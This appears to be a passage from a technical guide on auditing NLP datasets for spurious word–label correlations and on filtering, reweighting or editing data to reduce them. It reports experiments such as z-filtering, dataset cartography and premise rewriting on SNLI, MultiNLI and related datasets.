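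An auditor therefore has to test the model itself. Of the three checks below, the first is the easiest to run and the last gives the strongest evidence.

### Feeding the model a single word

Gardner and colleagues tested trained models on single-word inputs. They assigned each word that occurred at least 20 times to the label for which its z-statistic was highest. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest, which have little or no association with the label. They gave the model each word twice, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the two predicted probabilities of the label.

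In ALBERT, a small language model trained on SNLI, the strongly associated words raised the predicted probability by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, another inference dataset, the increase for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues attribute the gap to RTE's size, about a hundredth of SNLI's. That is plausible, but the models also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dataset size.

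The SNLI figures may understate the effect of words in hypotheses because they average a word's effects in the premise and the hypothesis. Premise words are balanced across SNLI's labels, so training gives a model little basis for associating a premise word with a label. If a word affects predictions only when it is in the hypothesis, the average is half its effect there, which would be about 29 points for entailment.

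The main weakness is that one-word premises are unrealistic, and a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence. Gardner and colleagues used them because swapping words in real sentences would mostly produce nonsense. The averages don't show which of the 50 words matter. Words with a high z also tend to be common, so part of the difference could reflect how models react to common and rare words in general.

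### Comparing accuracy on usual and unusual labels

A check by Serrano and colleagues uses real test examples. If a model relies on "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction, it should do well on contradictions that contain the word and worse on entailed or neutral pairs that contain it. They test many words at once:

1. For each label, take the 50 words with the highest z in the training data, leaving out stop words.
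2. Collect the test examples that contain at least one of these words.
3. Put an example in the "usual" set if its label is the one associated with a listed word in it, and in the "unusual" set if it contains a listed word associated with a different label.
4. Count the model's correct predictions in each set.
5. Calculate the probability that the usual set would contain at least as many correct predictions if chance alone decided which examples the model got right, with the total number of correct predictions unchanged.

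The last step is a permutation test, but it doesn't require shuffling because the calculation is the same as in Fisher's exact test. The rows of the table are usual and unusual examples, and the columns are right and wrong predictions. Suppose a word occurs in 80 usual and 20 unusual examples, and a model gets 78 of the usual ones and 12 of the unusual ones right. If errors were equally likely in both groups, about two of the ten would be in unusual examples, but eight are. The probability of eight or more under that assumption is about 1 in 42,000.

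An example with several listed words can belong to both sets, which tends to make the two accuracies more alike. But pooling the words gives one p-value for the whole model, so no correction for multiple tests is needed.

Serrano and colleagues applied the test to three datasets. In QQP, the task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They trained RoBERTa-large three times on each dataset. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, once on each dataset without any pretraining. These are the p-values:

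| Training data | RoBERTa-large, three runs | LSTM, one run |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2 × 10^−35, 1 × 10^−23, 2 × 10^−23 | 6 × 10^−83 |
| QQP | 2 × 10^−26, 3 × 10^−20, 2 × 10^−17 | about 10^−638 |
| QNLI | 0.006, 0.024, 0.053 | 3 × 10^−61 |

The evidence that the models rely on the flagged words is very strong for SNLI and QQP. For QNLI, whose words have the weakest associations of the three, the evidence is mixed for RoBERTa and very strong for the LSTM. Models can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on the same flagged words. Pretraining may have given RoBERTa better cues to use, although the two models also differ in design.

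These p-values also depend on the size of the test set, so an auditor should report the two accuracies next to them.

A gap in accuracy can have other causes. Unusual examples may be harder for any reader, since an entailed hypothesis with "nobody" requires an odd premise. Mislabelled examples also add to the gap. If an annotator marks a true contradiction with "sleeping" as neutral, the example goes into the unusual set, and a model that correctly predicts contradiction is scored as wrong.

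The check is least useful for the strongest artifacts. SNLI's test set has about 10,000 pairs. If "nobody" is as frequent there as in the training set, about 43 pairs would contain it, and we would expect fewer than one of those to have an unusual label. To test such a word, someone has to create examples that pair it with an unusual label.

### Editing the pattern out

Ravuru and Srivastava create examples by removing a pattern from a text without changing the correct label. Simply deleting a word such as "not" would often change the correct label, as Joshi and colleagues found. If the correct label stays the same but the model's confidence in it falls, the model was relying on the pattern.

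The test covered the ten patterns that UNMASK had found in MultiNLI and verified on held-out data. A first screen checked whether a model predicts the associated label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. All ten patterns passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa. GPT-4o then edited the examples to remove the pattern, with instructions to keep the relation between the sentences and not just swap in synonyms. The pattern's code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the new pair without being shown its intended label.

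For each pair of original and edited text, they measured the change in the predicted probability of the associated label. They counted a pattern as used if this probability fell by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. The verdicts were the same in all three training runs of each model:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Examples edited | Average fall (BERT) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
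| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | 15.0 points | Both |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | 13.2 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | 11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | 8.6 | Both |
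| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| "All" or similar in one sentence, "nothing" or similar in the other | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There" or "is" in premise, "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

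The check confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the check for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a model does not necessarily exploit a strong association in the data.

The general point is right, but this pattern is poor evidence for it. Its average fall of 7.4 points is larger than those of two confirmed patterns. It failed the test because only 27 examples were available (p = 0.11). With the same average and spread, about 70 examples would have been enough to confirm it. If the true effect is as large as the observed one, the test had only about a 15% chance of confirming it, so the verdict should be "undecided".

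The difference between BERT and RoBERTa also needs care. RoBERTa's p-value for the pattern with "there" and "no" is 0.91, which is consistent with an effect near zero. Its p-values for the other two patterns that only BERT used are 0.10 and 0.17, which do not rule out a modest effect. Because both models were tested on the same edited texts, a better test is to subtract one model's change from the other's for each text and check whether the average difference is clearly above zero.

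One problem with the edits is that some change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted MultiNLI edits and found that 45 strictly kept the label and five were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turn a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect model's average probability of contradiction could fall by up to 10 points, about as large a drop as the table shows for any contradiction pattern. Changed labels can't fully explain the three patterns that only BERT used, because RoBERTa's predictions barely changed on the same edits, but they might fully explain the two contradiction patterns that both models used.

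Other edits remove too little. In one hypothesis, no temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows this style. In the edited version, they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The code's list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so it counts the edited version as free of negation. A model that relies on negation in general could still use what remains, so the check would understate that reliance.

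To help separate these effects, the auditor can create control texts by having the same language model rewrite the same texts to a similar extent while leaving the pattern in place. Only a fall larger than the one on these control texts counts as evidence that the trained model uses the pattern.

### Edits that remove several patterns at once

The edit about Nepal removed four patterns together. When a text contained several of the ten patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them all, and Ravuru and Srivastava attributed the whole change in the prediction to each removed pattern. They acknowledge that the measured fall is therefore an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

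Suppose removing only a negation word lowers the model's predicted probability of contradiction by 10 points, and removing only "every" from the premise changes nothing. If the edits always remove both words, the check attributes a 10-point drop to each and wrongly confirms that the model uses "every". This problem could affect much of the MultiNLI table, because the first three patterns all measure shared words and five of the six contradiction patterns involve overlapping lists of negation words.

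For CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments, they also ran a stricter test that removes one pattern at a time and keeps the others. BERT appeared to use all ten patterns when they were removed together, and nine when they were removed one at a time. The exception was interjections, with a p-value of 0.07. Most of the toxicity findings therefore hold under the stricter test, but they did not run it on MultiNLI.

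To separate the effects of two patterns, the auditor needs four versions of each text: the original, one without the first pattern, one without the second, and one without either. These versions also show whether the patterns reinforce each other. If one pattern can't be removed from a text without removing the other, the auditor should report them as a single pattern.

### Sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the check to the groups of sentiment words flagged in two sets of movie reviews, IMDB and SST-2. They had enough examples to test eight groups on IMDB and five on SST-2. By their criteria, BERT used none of these groups, and the average change was 0.7 points on IMDB and 0.3 on SST-2. They had expected this and regard it as evidence that the check filters out legitimate words.

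A simpler explanation is that the edit has to preserve the sentiment, so the new text must express it in other words. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, and one that loses "terrible" usually has plenty of other complaints. The result shows that BERT doesn't need these particular words when the rest of the review is clear, but not that it would judge "not terrible" correctly. Schwartz and Stanovsky's sentiment model made this kind of mistake when it was almost certain that a "great surprise" meant a positive review.

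The toxicity results also suggest that the check does not separate legitimate words from spurious ones. Insults are proper evidence of toxicity, yet removing derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect in CivilComments, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. The check measures how an edit changes a model's prediction, and the auditor still has to decide from the task whether that change is a fault.

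### Large language models

ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards. Few researchers have run comparable checks on current large language models, and none of the studies below tests words that a significance test flagged in a labelled dataset.

The closest study is by Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They planted shortcuts in the training data of six open-weight models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. In one task, the models graded solutions to mathematics problems, each followed by someone's opinion of the solution. "I think this solution is incorrect" followed 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones. In the other task, the models distinguished attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. In the training data, 95% of the attorneys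 were men and 95% of the paralegals were women.

They then tested the models with the association intact, absent or reversed. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model that ranks every pair in the wrong order gets 0.

| | Association intact | No association | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
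| Mathematics, trained on the task | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics, not trained on it | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Occupation, trained on the task | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Occupation, not trained on it | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Models of this size can learn a strong shortcut. In the occupation task, reversing the association with gender hardly affected the untrained models but brought the trained ones far below chance, so the trained models must have learned to use gender from the training data. In the mathematics task, the models' outputs already followed the stated opinion before any training on the task, so an audit of that task's training data would not have found the cause. However, both shortcuts were much stronger than most flagged words, and the mathematics was hard enough to grade that following the opinion was easier.

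Outsiders rarely know what a large model was trained on, which makes this check harder. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on links between sentence structure and subject area, but it calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because it could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2, the collection of tasks it studied.

The texts that large models write are only indirect evidence of whether those models use the flagged words to classify. Proebsting and Poliak found that a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, compared with 72% on SNLI's own hypotheses. GPT-4 evidently produces many of the same give-away words as crowd workers, but a model can write these words and still use both the premise and the hypothesis when it classifies other people's sentences.

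An auditor can compare a closed model's accuracy on examples with usual and unusual labels, because this requires only the model's answers. But if the training data are unknown, a gap in accuracy can't be traced to the dataset under audit. The model may have learned to rely on the flagged words from other data, or the unusual examples may be harder.

### Recognizing a dataset from its traces in a model

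Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026), in *idSCD*, turn the question around. They use the associations between words and classes inside a model to infer which datasets it was trained on. Their method builds on *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024), which identifies spurious correlations from a classifier's weights instead of its errors. It has four steps:

1. Extract thousands of keywords and short phrases from the datasets, leaving out the names of the classes.
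2. Feed each keyword to the model and compare the resulting internal vector with the weight vector of each class, using cosine similarity. Subtract the keyword's lowest similarity to any class from the others, which gives a score for every keyword and class.
3. Train a reference model on the candidate dataset alone and calculate the same scores for it.
4. Correlate the two sets of scores. A high correlation suggests that the inspected model's training data included the candidate.

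The researchers tested this with Pythia-14M, a model with only 14 million parameters, on datasets for emotions, sections of medical abstracts and the native language of people writing in English. In a controlled test, they compared a model trained on all the datasets in a group with a model trained on all but one of them. The difference between the two models' scores always matched the missing dataset better than any other.

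The practical version, which needs only the inspected model and the reference model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 for emotions and beat four existing methods. Its largest lead, more than 60%, was on the medical data, but the researchers made those five datasets by splitting one collection by topic, which favours a method based on vocabulary. For native languages, where the datasets shared fewer keywords, it was about 3% behind the best alternative.

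The method requires access to the model's weights, and a similar dataset with the same artifacts can also produce a match. The result is evidence that training leaves a dataset's word–class associations in a model's weights, at least when the model is very small. The scores don't distinguish legitimate associations from faulty ones, and a keyword's vector can lie close to a class without affecting the prediction for a whole sentence. An auditor could use such scores to choose words for the editing check, but would still need to run that check.

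## Removing or reweighting examples

If a model uses the flagged words, the auditor can remove some of the training examples that show the association or give them less weight. The auditor can find these examples from the counts behind each test. Either method can make a dataset look much more balanced, but models trained on it often change less than the data does.

### Filtering by z-statistic

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, turned the z-statistic into a filter called z-filtering. It goes through a dataset in batches and copies the acceptable examples into a new dataset. For each batch, it takes these steps:

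1. Calculate z for every feature and label in the new dataset as it stands.
2. For each label, flag the 20 features with the highest z.
3. Reject every example in the batch that contains a feature flagged for its own label, and add the rest to the new dataset.

Suppose there are two labels and each batch is a single example. To keep the numbers small, let the filter flag any word with a z above 1.2 instead of the top 20. With p0 = 1/2, a word's z for a label is the number of kept examples containing the word that have the label, minus the number that don't, divided by the square root of their total.

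| Hypothesis | Label | z of "nobody" for contradiction, before this example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody sleeps" | Contradiction | none yet | Keep |
| "Nobody sings" | Contradiction | 1.00 | Keep |
| "Nobody swims" | Contradiction | 1.41 | Reject |
| "Nobody runs" | Entailment | 1.41 | Keep |
| "Nobody eats" | Contradiction | 0.58 | Keep |

The filter rejects "Nobody swims" but keeps "Nobody eats", because the entailed example between them lowers z. If the entailed example had come third, the filter would have kept all five. The result depends on the order, so an auditor should shuffle the data before filtering.

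Besides words, Wu and colleagues tested two-word phrases, hypothesis length, the overlap between premise and hypothesis, and the label predicted by a hypothesis-only model. The z-statistics for the predicted label in SNLI, between 422 and 436, imply that the hypothesis-only model was right for about 80% of the training pairs. To reduce that accuracy to a third, the filter has to drop about 70% of the dataset. It actually dropped 77%, leaving 127,000 pairs.

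To replace the lost examples, they trained the language model GPT-2 on SNLI and had it write new ones. GPT-2 had learned the artifacts too, and z-filtering rejected about 85% of its pairs. They then retrained it to imitate the SNLI pairs that had passed the filter and to avoid the flagged features of the pairs that had failed. Judging from the published dataset sizes, the rejection rate fell to about 60%.

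The highest z in the final dataset was about 17, down from over 400 but still far above the significance threshold of 4.96. The filter acts only on the top 20 features for each label, so once a feature leaves that group, its z can rise again until it returns. The leading features therefore settle at nearly the same z. A word with a z of 17 can still occur in 144 pairs that all have the same label.

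*FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) applied the filter to financial hypotheses written by language models, with counts of financial terms as an extra feature. Flagging more features or using smaller batches removed more examples and left lower z-statistics in the remaining data.

### What z-filtering achieved

Wu and colleagues trained BERT on several versions of the data. They tested it on the ordinary SNLI test set and on its "hard" pairs, the third or so that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

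| Training data | Pairs | Ordinary test | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 549,000 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| SNLI after z-filtering | 127,000 | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| SNLI and GPT-2's pairs, no z-filtering | 3,717,000 | 90.8% | 80.8% |
| SNLI and the retrained GPT-2's pairs, no z-filtering | 2,577,000 | 90.9% | 82.0% |
| SNLI and the retrained GPT-2's pairs, both z-filtered | 928,000 | 88.1% | 82.8% |

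The full method gained 2.5 points on the hard pairs and lost 2.4 on the ordinary test. The two scores imply that accuracy on the easier pairs fell from about 95% to 91%. Some loss is expected when a model can no longer predict the label from the hypothesis alone, but a model that had learned to compare the sentences properly would still have got those pairs right.

Filtering SNLI to less than a quarter of its size, without adding examples, hardly changed accuracy on the hard pairs. That is a respectable result for so little data, but it means the improvement depended on the new examples. The pairs from the retrained GPT-2 produced about two thirds of the gain even without a final filter, and they did not lower accuracy on the ordinary test. The z-statistics were therefore most useful as a guide for writing new examples.

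Applied to MultiNLI, the same approach raised BERT's accuracy from 54% to 68% on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs in which the two sentences share most of their words but the first often does not entail the second. RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, benefited less, gaining 1.5 points on the hard SNLI pairs and less than one point on the hard MultiNLI pairs.

Filtering could also effectively remove the words most strongly associated with a label, such as "nobody", from the data, as Gardner and colleagues warn. To bring contradictions down to one third of the SNLI pairs with "nobody", a filter would have to keep all 13 pairs with other labels and only six or seven of the 2,368 contradictions, leaving about 20 pairs. Even if the filter allowed a z-statistic of 17, it could keep only about 170 contradictions, and they would still make up 93% of the remaining pairs with the word.

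### Filtering by what a model finds ambiguous

Another kind of filter uses a model's behaviour instead of word counts. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability that RoBERTa-large gave to each training example's assigned label after every pass through the data. The mean of these probabilities is the model's confidence in the example, and their standard deviation is the example's variability. An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 has a variability of 0.30, while one that stays at 0.95 has a variability of 0. Swayamdipta and colleagues called the examples with the highest variability "ambiguous". Most examples were easy, with high confidence and low variability. Those with low confidence and low variability often had wrong labels.

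They then trained new models on the most ambiguous third of SNLI. These scored 92.2% on the SNLI test set and 63.5% on NLI Diagnostics, a separately built test set. Models trained on all of SNLI scored 92.0% and 61.8%, and those trained on a random third scored 91.3% and 60.4%. The gains are modest, and each figure is the best of three runs, but training on only the ambiguous third did not reduce accuracy on the SNLI test set. For MultiNLI, training on the ambiguous third raised the NLI Diagnostics score from 65.0% to 66.9%.

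Gardner and colleagues balanced the labels in SNLI's ambiguous examples and then tested the words. Far fewer words departed significantly from equal label shares than in a random sample of the same size. The drop covered both common words with a slight skew and rarer words with a strong one, although the selection never used word counts. A likely reason is that a model quickly becomes confident about pairs with giveaway words, so those pairs have low variability and are less likely to be selected as ambiguous.

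A harsher filter, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on small parts of a dataset and removes the examples that they usually classify correctly. *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) used it to cut SNLI to a tenth of its size. RoBERTa's accuracy on the standard SNLI test fell from 89.6% to 62.6%, while its average on ten tests from outside SNLI rose from 61.7% to 65.8%.

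That average is misleading because three of the ten tests, all parts of HANS, account for the entire gain. On the other seven, the average change was close to zero. Accuracy also fell on all six kinds of slightly altered SNLI test sentences, such as ones with swapped characters. The same kind of filtering reduced accuracy on outside data in question answering and image classification. AFLite seems to have corrected one weakness, the reliance on shared words, but with a large loss of accuracy.

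### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Reweighting keeps every example but changes how much each one counts in training. Serrano and colleagues gave each example i a weight q_i. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For every word w and label l, they should also satisfy

(total weight of examples with w and l) / (total weight of examples with w) = 1/K

where K is the number of labels. In SNLI, each word's contradictions should therefore have a third of its total weight.

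One word is easy to balance. If each contradiction with "nobody" has a weight of 1, each of the 13 other pairs needs a weight of about 364. But those pairs contain other words, whose balance changes as well. With thousands of words there may be no exact solution, so Serrano and colleagues searched for weights that make the sum of squared deviations from 1/K as small as possible. They wrote each weight as

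q_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

which guarantees positive weights that add up to 1, whatever values the search chooses for the scores s. During training, they multiplied each example's loss, the penalty for a poor prediction, by its weight and by the number of examples.

Imbalance is the average distance between a label's weighted share and 1/K. An imbalance of 0.057 means the shares differ from 1/K by 5.7 percentage points on average. The table also shows the imbalance of 200 randomly chosen bigrams, which the weights were not designed to balance. The last result it shows is the median p-value from three RoBERTa models in the comparison of usual and unusual labels.

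| | Words balanced | Word imbalance | Bigram imbalance | Median p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 | 10^−23 → 2 × 10^−14 |
| MultiNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 → 0.084 | – | – |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 | 0.02 → 0.37 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 | 3 × 10^−20 → 6 × 10^−7 |

On MultiNLI, reweighting almost quadrupled the imbalance. Serrano and colleagues point out that the imbalance was already very low and therefore hard to reduce. That explains why reweighting did not help, but not why it made the imbalance worse, because the search could have kept the weights equal. The search minimized squared deviations rather than the average distance shown in the table, which may be why the average got worse. Serrano and colleagues did not train models on the reweighted MultiNLI.

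The models trained on reweighted SNLI and QQP remained clearly biased. For SNLI, the change in the median p-value corresponds to a fall in z from about 10 to 7.6. Since the test examples were the same, the gap in accuracy between usual and unusual labels probably shrank by only about a quarter. For QNLI, the evidence of bias, which was already mixed, disappeared. Validation accuracy changed by about a point.

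### Why the models stayed biased

RoBERTa might have learned the associations in pretraining. To check this, Serrano and colleagues also trained LSTMs, which had seen no other data, on the reweighted datasets. All the LSTMs were biased. On SNLI, the p-value rose only from 10^−83 to 10^−75, and on QQP it fell from 10^−638 to 10^−762. Pretraining therefore can't be the only source of the remaining bias.

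They suggest some examples with unusual labels may be poor. A photo caption rarely reveals whether something is a person's favourite, so SNLI hypotheses with "favorite" are mostly neutral. The few entailments and contradictions with this word may be badly written or wrongly labelled, and weighting them more heavily does not correct these errors.

Another explanation is a lack of variety. The reweighted data still contain 2,368 different contradictions with "nobody" but only 13 pairs with other labels. By the usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σq)²/Σq², the balanced set is equivalent to only about 29 equally weighted pairs. A model can memorize the 13 pairs without learning how "nobody" works in an entailment.

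Serrano and colleagues' third explanation is that bigrams can still predict the label. If one of the 13 pairs contains an uncommon phrase, the pair's large weight associates that phrase with the pair's label. The method corrects these associations for single words but not for bigrams. In SNLI, the average bigram imbalance doubled after reweighting. They think a model could learn the old word associations through these phrases.

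This explanation is plausible, but the results on the three datasets don't fit it well. QNLI's bigram imbalance rose by more than QQP's, yet only the RoBERTa models trained on QNLI lost their measurable bias. Randomly chosen bigrams also tend to be rare, and unequal weights make the label shares of rare phrases vary more even if no systematic association exists. Nobody tested whether the models used these phrases.

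The effect of reweighting may also depend on the training method. A large network can fit nearly every training example, and once the loss on an example is close to zero, multiplying that loss by a weight has little effect.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in models. Wu and colleagues similarly found that filtering SNLI alone brought almost no gain on the hard pairs. They got better results with new pairs, which can supply variety that the existing data lacks.

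### Reweighting only the last layer

Training a model normally and then retraining only its last layer on a balanced set takes less computation. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this with the patterns their software had found. For each pattern, they grouped the training examples by label and by whether the pattern was present, then took the same number from each group.

On CivilComments, they measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identity groups. BERT's lowest score among these 16 categories rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The lowest score depended on the choice of patterns. With the ten words of highest PMI, it averaged 64.8% and varied widely between runs. When the candidate words also had to pass the significance and replication tests, it was 68.2% and varied much less.

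On MultiNLI, the same method lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that retraining only the last layer can't reweight syntactic patterns that are spread across three labels. The method may therefore not work on other tasks, even though it worked on toxic comments.

### Can a dataset be balanced too much?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing faces a dilemma. If only single words are balanced, a model can use phrases, as in their four reviews with "very good" and "not good". If every combination of words is balanced, nothing is left to learn. Their example is a task in which the label is 1 if exactly one of two features is present:

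| Feature A | Feature B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither feature is informative on its own, but together they determine the label. To balance the pairs, we would have to add a copy of each row with the opposite label, and then no model could do better than guessing. Likewise, if a text dataset is balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, the texts contain no information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing could remove all spurious correlations and still leave enough for a model to learn.

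They also doubt that a perfectly balanced dataset is desirable. Readers rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out. For example, when asked who the US president is, they assume the question is about the present and not about a television series. A model trained on a perfectly balanced dataset would not learn such defaults.

The experiments support the first half of the dilemma. When Serrano and colleagues balanced words across labels, the associations between bigrams and labels got worse. Wu and colleagues also filtered on phrases, length and overlap, and still found associations. There is some evidence for the other half too. AFLite's 27-point loss on SNLI is what we would expect if a filter removes useful examples along with the artifacts, though the smaller training set must account for part of it. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Swayamdipta and colleagues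 found that training on only the most ambiguous examples failed altogether when these made up less than about a quarter of the data. Replacing a few of them with easy examples fixed the problem.

An auditor doesn't need to remove every spurious correlation from a dataset. The ambiguous third of SNLI had fewer word–label associations, and models trained on it performed slightly better. Schwartz and Stanovsky also accept that partial balancing can help models generalize.

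Their argument is also weaker for tasks with two inputs. In NLI, the aim is to stop the hypothesis from revealing the label by itself. If every hypothesis appeared with three premises, one for each label, its words and phrases would be perfectly balanced across labels, and a model could still learn the task by comparing the two sentences. VQA2.0, a dataset of questions about images, applies this idea by pairing each question with two images that require different answers. Filtering can rarely achieve this balance because the original dataset lacks the necessary examples. Sentiment analysis has no second input, so the dilemma applies in full.

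### What to measure after filtering

A lower z-statistic after filtering is weak evidence of success, since removing examples at random also lowers it. After any filtering or reweighting, the auditor should measure:

- **The examples left for each flagged word and label.** An even label share means little if it rests on a dozen examples. For weighted data, the effective sample size is the relevant number.
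- **The associations in a random sample of the same size.** The filter has helped only if the filtered data have weaker associations than this sample.
- **Features that the filter did not use.** These include longer phrases, sentence length and overlap. In NLI, a newly trained hypothesis-only model can detect others that the auditor has not thought of.
- **The accuracy of models trained on the new data and on the random sample.** Both need several training runs, because scores on tests such as HANS can vary by several points between runs.
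- **Accuracy on each test set separately.** The tests should include the original test set, examples with unusual labels, data from other sources and slightly altered sentences. An average can hide a loss on most of them.
- **The new model's use of the flagged words.** The gap in accuracy between usual and unusual labels is more informative here than the p-value, which can rise by nine orders of magnitude while most of the gap remains.

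## Adding or editing examples and training against flagged patterns

An auditor can add variety that a dataset lacks by creating new examples, often by editing existing ones. Removing or reweighting examples can't do this. Alternatively, the auditor can keep the data and change the training so that the flagged patterns are less useful to the model.

### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner and colleagues worked out when small edits to existing texts remove a word's association with a label. Their result is for two equally common labels and describes the edited texts alone, without the originals. It depends on two numbers for each word:

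- s is the share of edited texts containing the word whose label changed in the edit.
- e is the share of edited texts containing the word in which the editor added it.

If the label's share among the original texts with the word is 1/2 + d, their formula can be rearranged to give its share among the edited texts:

1/2 + d(1 − e)(1 − 2s)

The association disappears if d = 0, e = 1 or s = 1/2. If d = 0, there was nothing to correct. For e to be 1 for every word, editors would have to delete every word in a text and insert every word it lacks, which is impossible in practice. That leaves s = 1/2, so edits should change the label about half the time.

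Suppose 80 of 100 reviews with "amazing" are positive, so d = 0.3. Editors rewrite each review once and always keep the word, so e = 0.

| Edits that change the label | Positive share, edited reviews | Positive share, originals and edits together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 50% | 65% |
| All | 20% | 50% |

If the edited reviews replace the originals, half of the edits should change the label. If the originals stay in the training data and every edit keeps the word, all of the edits should change the label. With three labels and edits that replace the originals, two thirds of the edits should change the label, provided that editors choose the other two labels equally often.

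The formula also assumes that whether an editor adds or removes a word is unrelated to whether the label changes. Real editors often break this assumption. Someone who turns a negative review into a positive one may add "amazing", and someone who does the reverse will probably delete it. Such edits can create an association even if the original reviews had none. Gardner and colleagues accept that no human edits will satisfy their assumptions and treat the result as a guideline. They advise dataset makers to change the label in about half of their edits, whichever words they edit, and to test the edited data.

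The idea was tested on an earlier project's edits to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, and IMDb, a set of movie reviews. For the median word in BoolQ, 43% of the edits changed the label. Many words were significantly associated with the positive label in the original questions, but almost none had that association in the edited ones. In IMDb, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews showed no visible improvement over the originals.

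The contrast fits the theory, but neither result is conclusive. So many BoolQ words leaned toward the positive label that the original questions may have had more positive answers, in which case the edits corrected the label totals as much as the word associations. For IMDb, the formula predicts that a word left in the text will become associated with the opposite label. The comparison covered only the overall spread of the words' label shares, which can stay the same either because every word switched labels or because editors moved the praise and complaints along with the labels. Tracking individual words from the original to the edited reviews would distinguish these two cases.

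### Rewriting the premise

In NLI, an editor can leave the flagged word alone and change the other sentence. Román Jaimes automated this for SNLI:

1. Take training pairs whose hypothesis contains one of the 20 bigrams with the highest log-frequency LMI.
2. Have GPT-5 mini change as few words of the premise as possible so that a different label becomes correct. Entailments become contradictions and vice versa. Half of the neutral pairs become entailments and half become contradictions.
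3. Have GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check each new pair, and discard it unless both approve.
4. Take a model already trained on SNLI and continue its training on 14,631 of the original pairs, their 14,631 rewritten versions and 29,262 random SNLI pairs, with a new random draw for each pass through the data.

In one rewritten pair, two boys are jumping on a trampoline "inside", so the label for the hypothesis "The boys are outside" changes from entailment to contradiction.

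The test used 468 pairs from SNLI's validation data and a rewritten version of each. The main measure was consistency, which is how often the model gets both the original pair and its rewritten version right. A model that reads only the hypothesis always scores 0% because it gives both versions the same answer. These are the results for ELECTRA-small:

| Further training | Ordinary validation accuracy | Accuracy on originals and rewrites | Consistency |
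|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Flagged pairs and rewrites only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| The same, mixed with random SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Román Jaimes attributes the five-point loss without random pairs to "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they train on new data. The mix of labels may also be part of the reason. No rewritten pair is neutral, so neutral pairs make up only about a sixth of the flagged pairs and rewrites combined, compared with a third of SNLI. A model trained on them alone would probably predict "neutral" too rarely.

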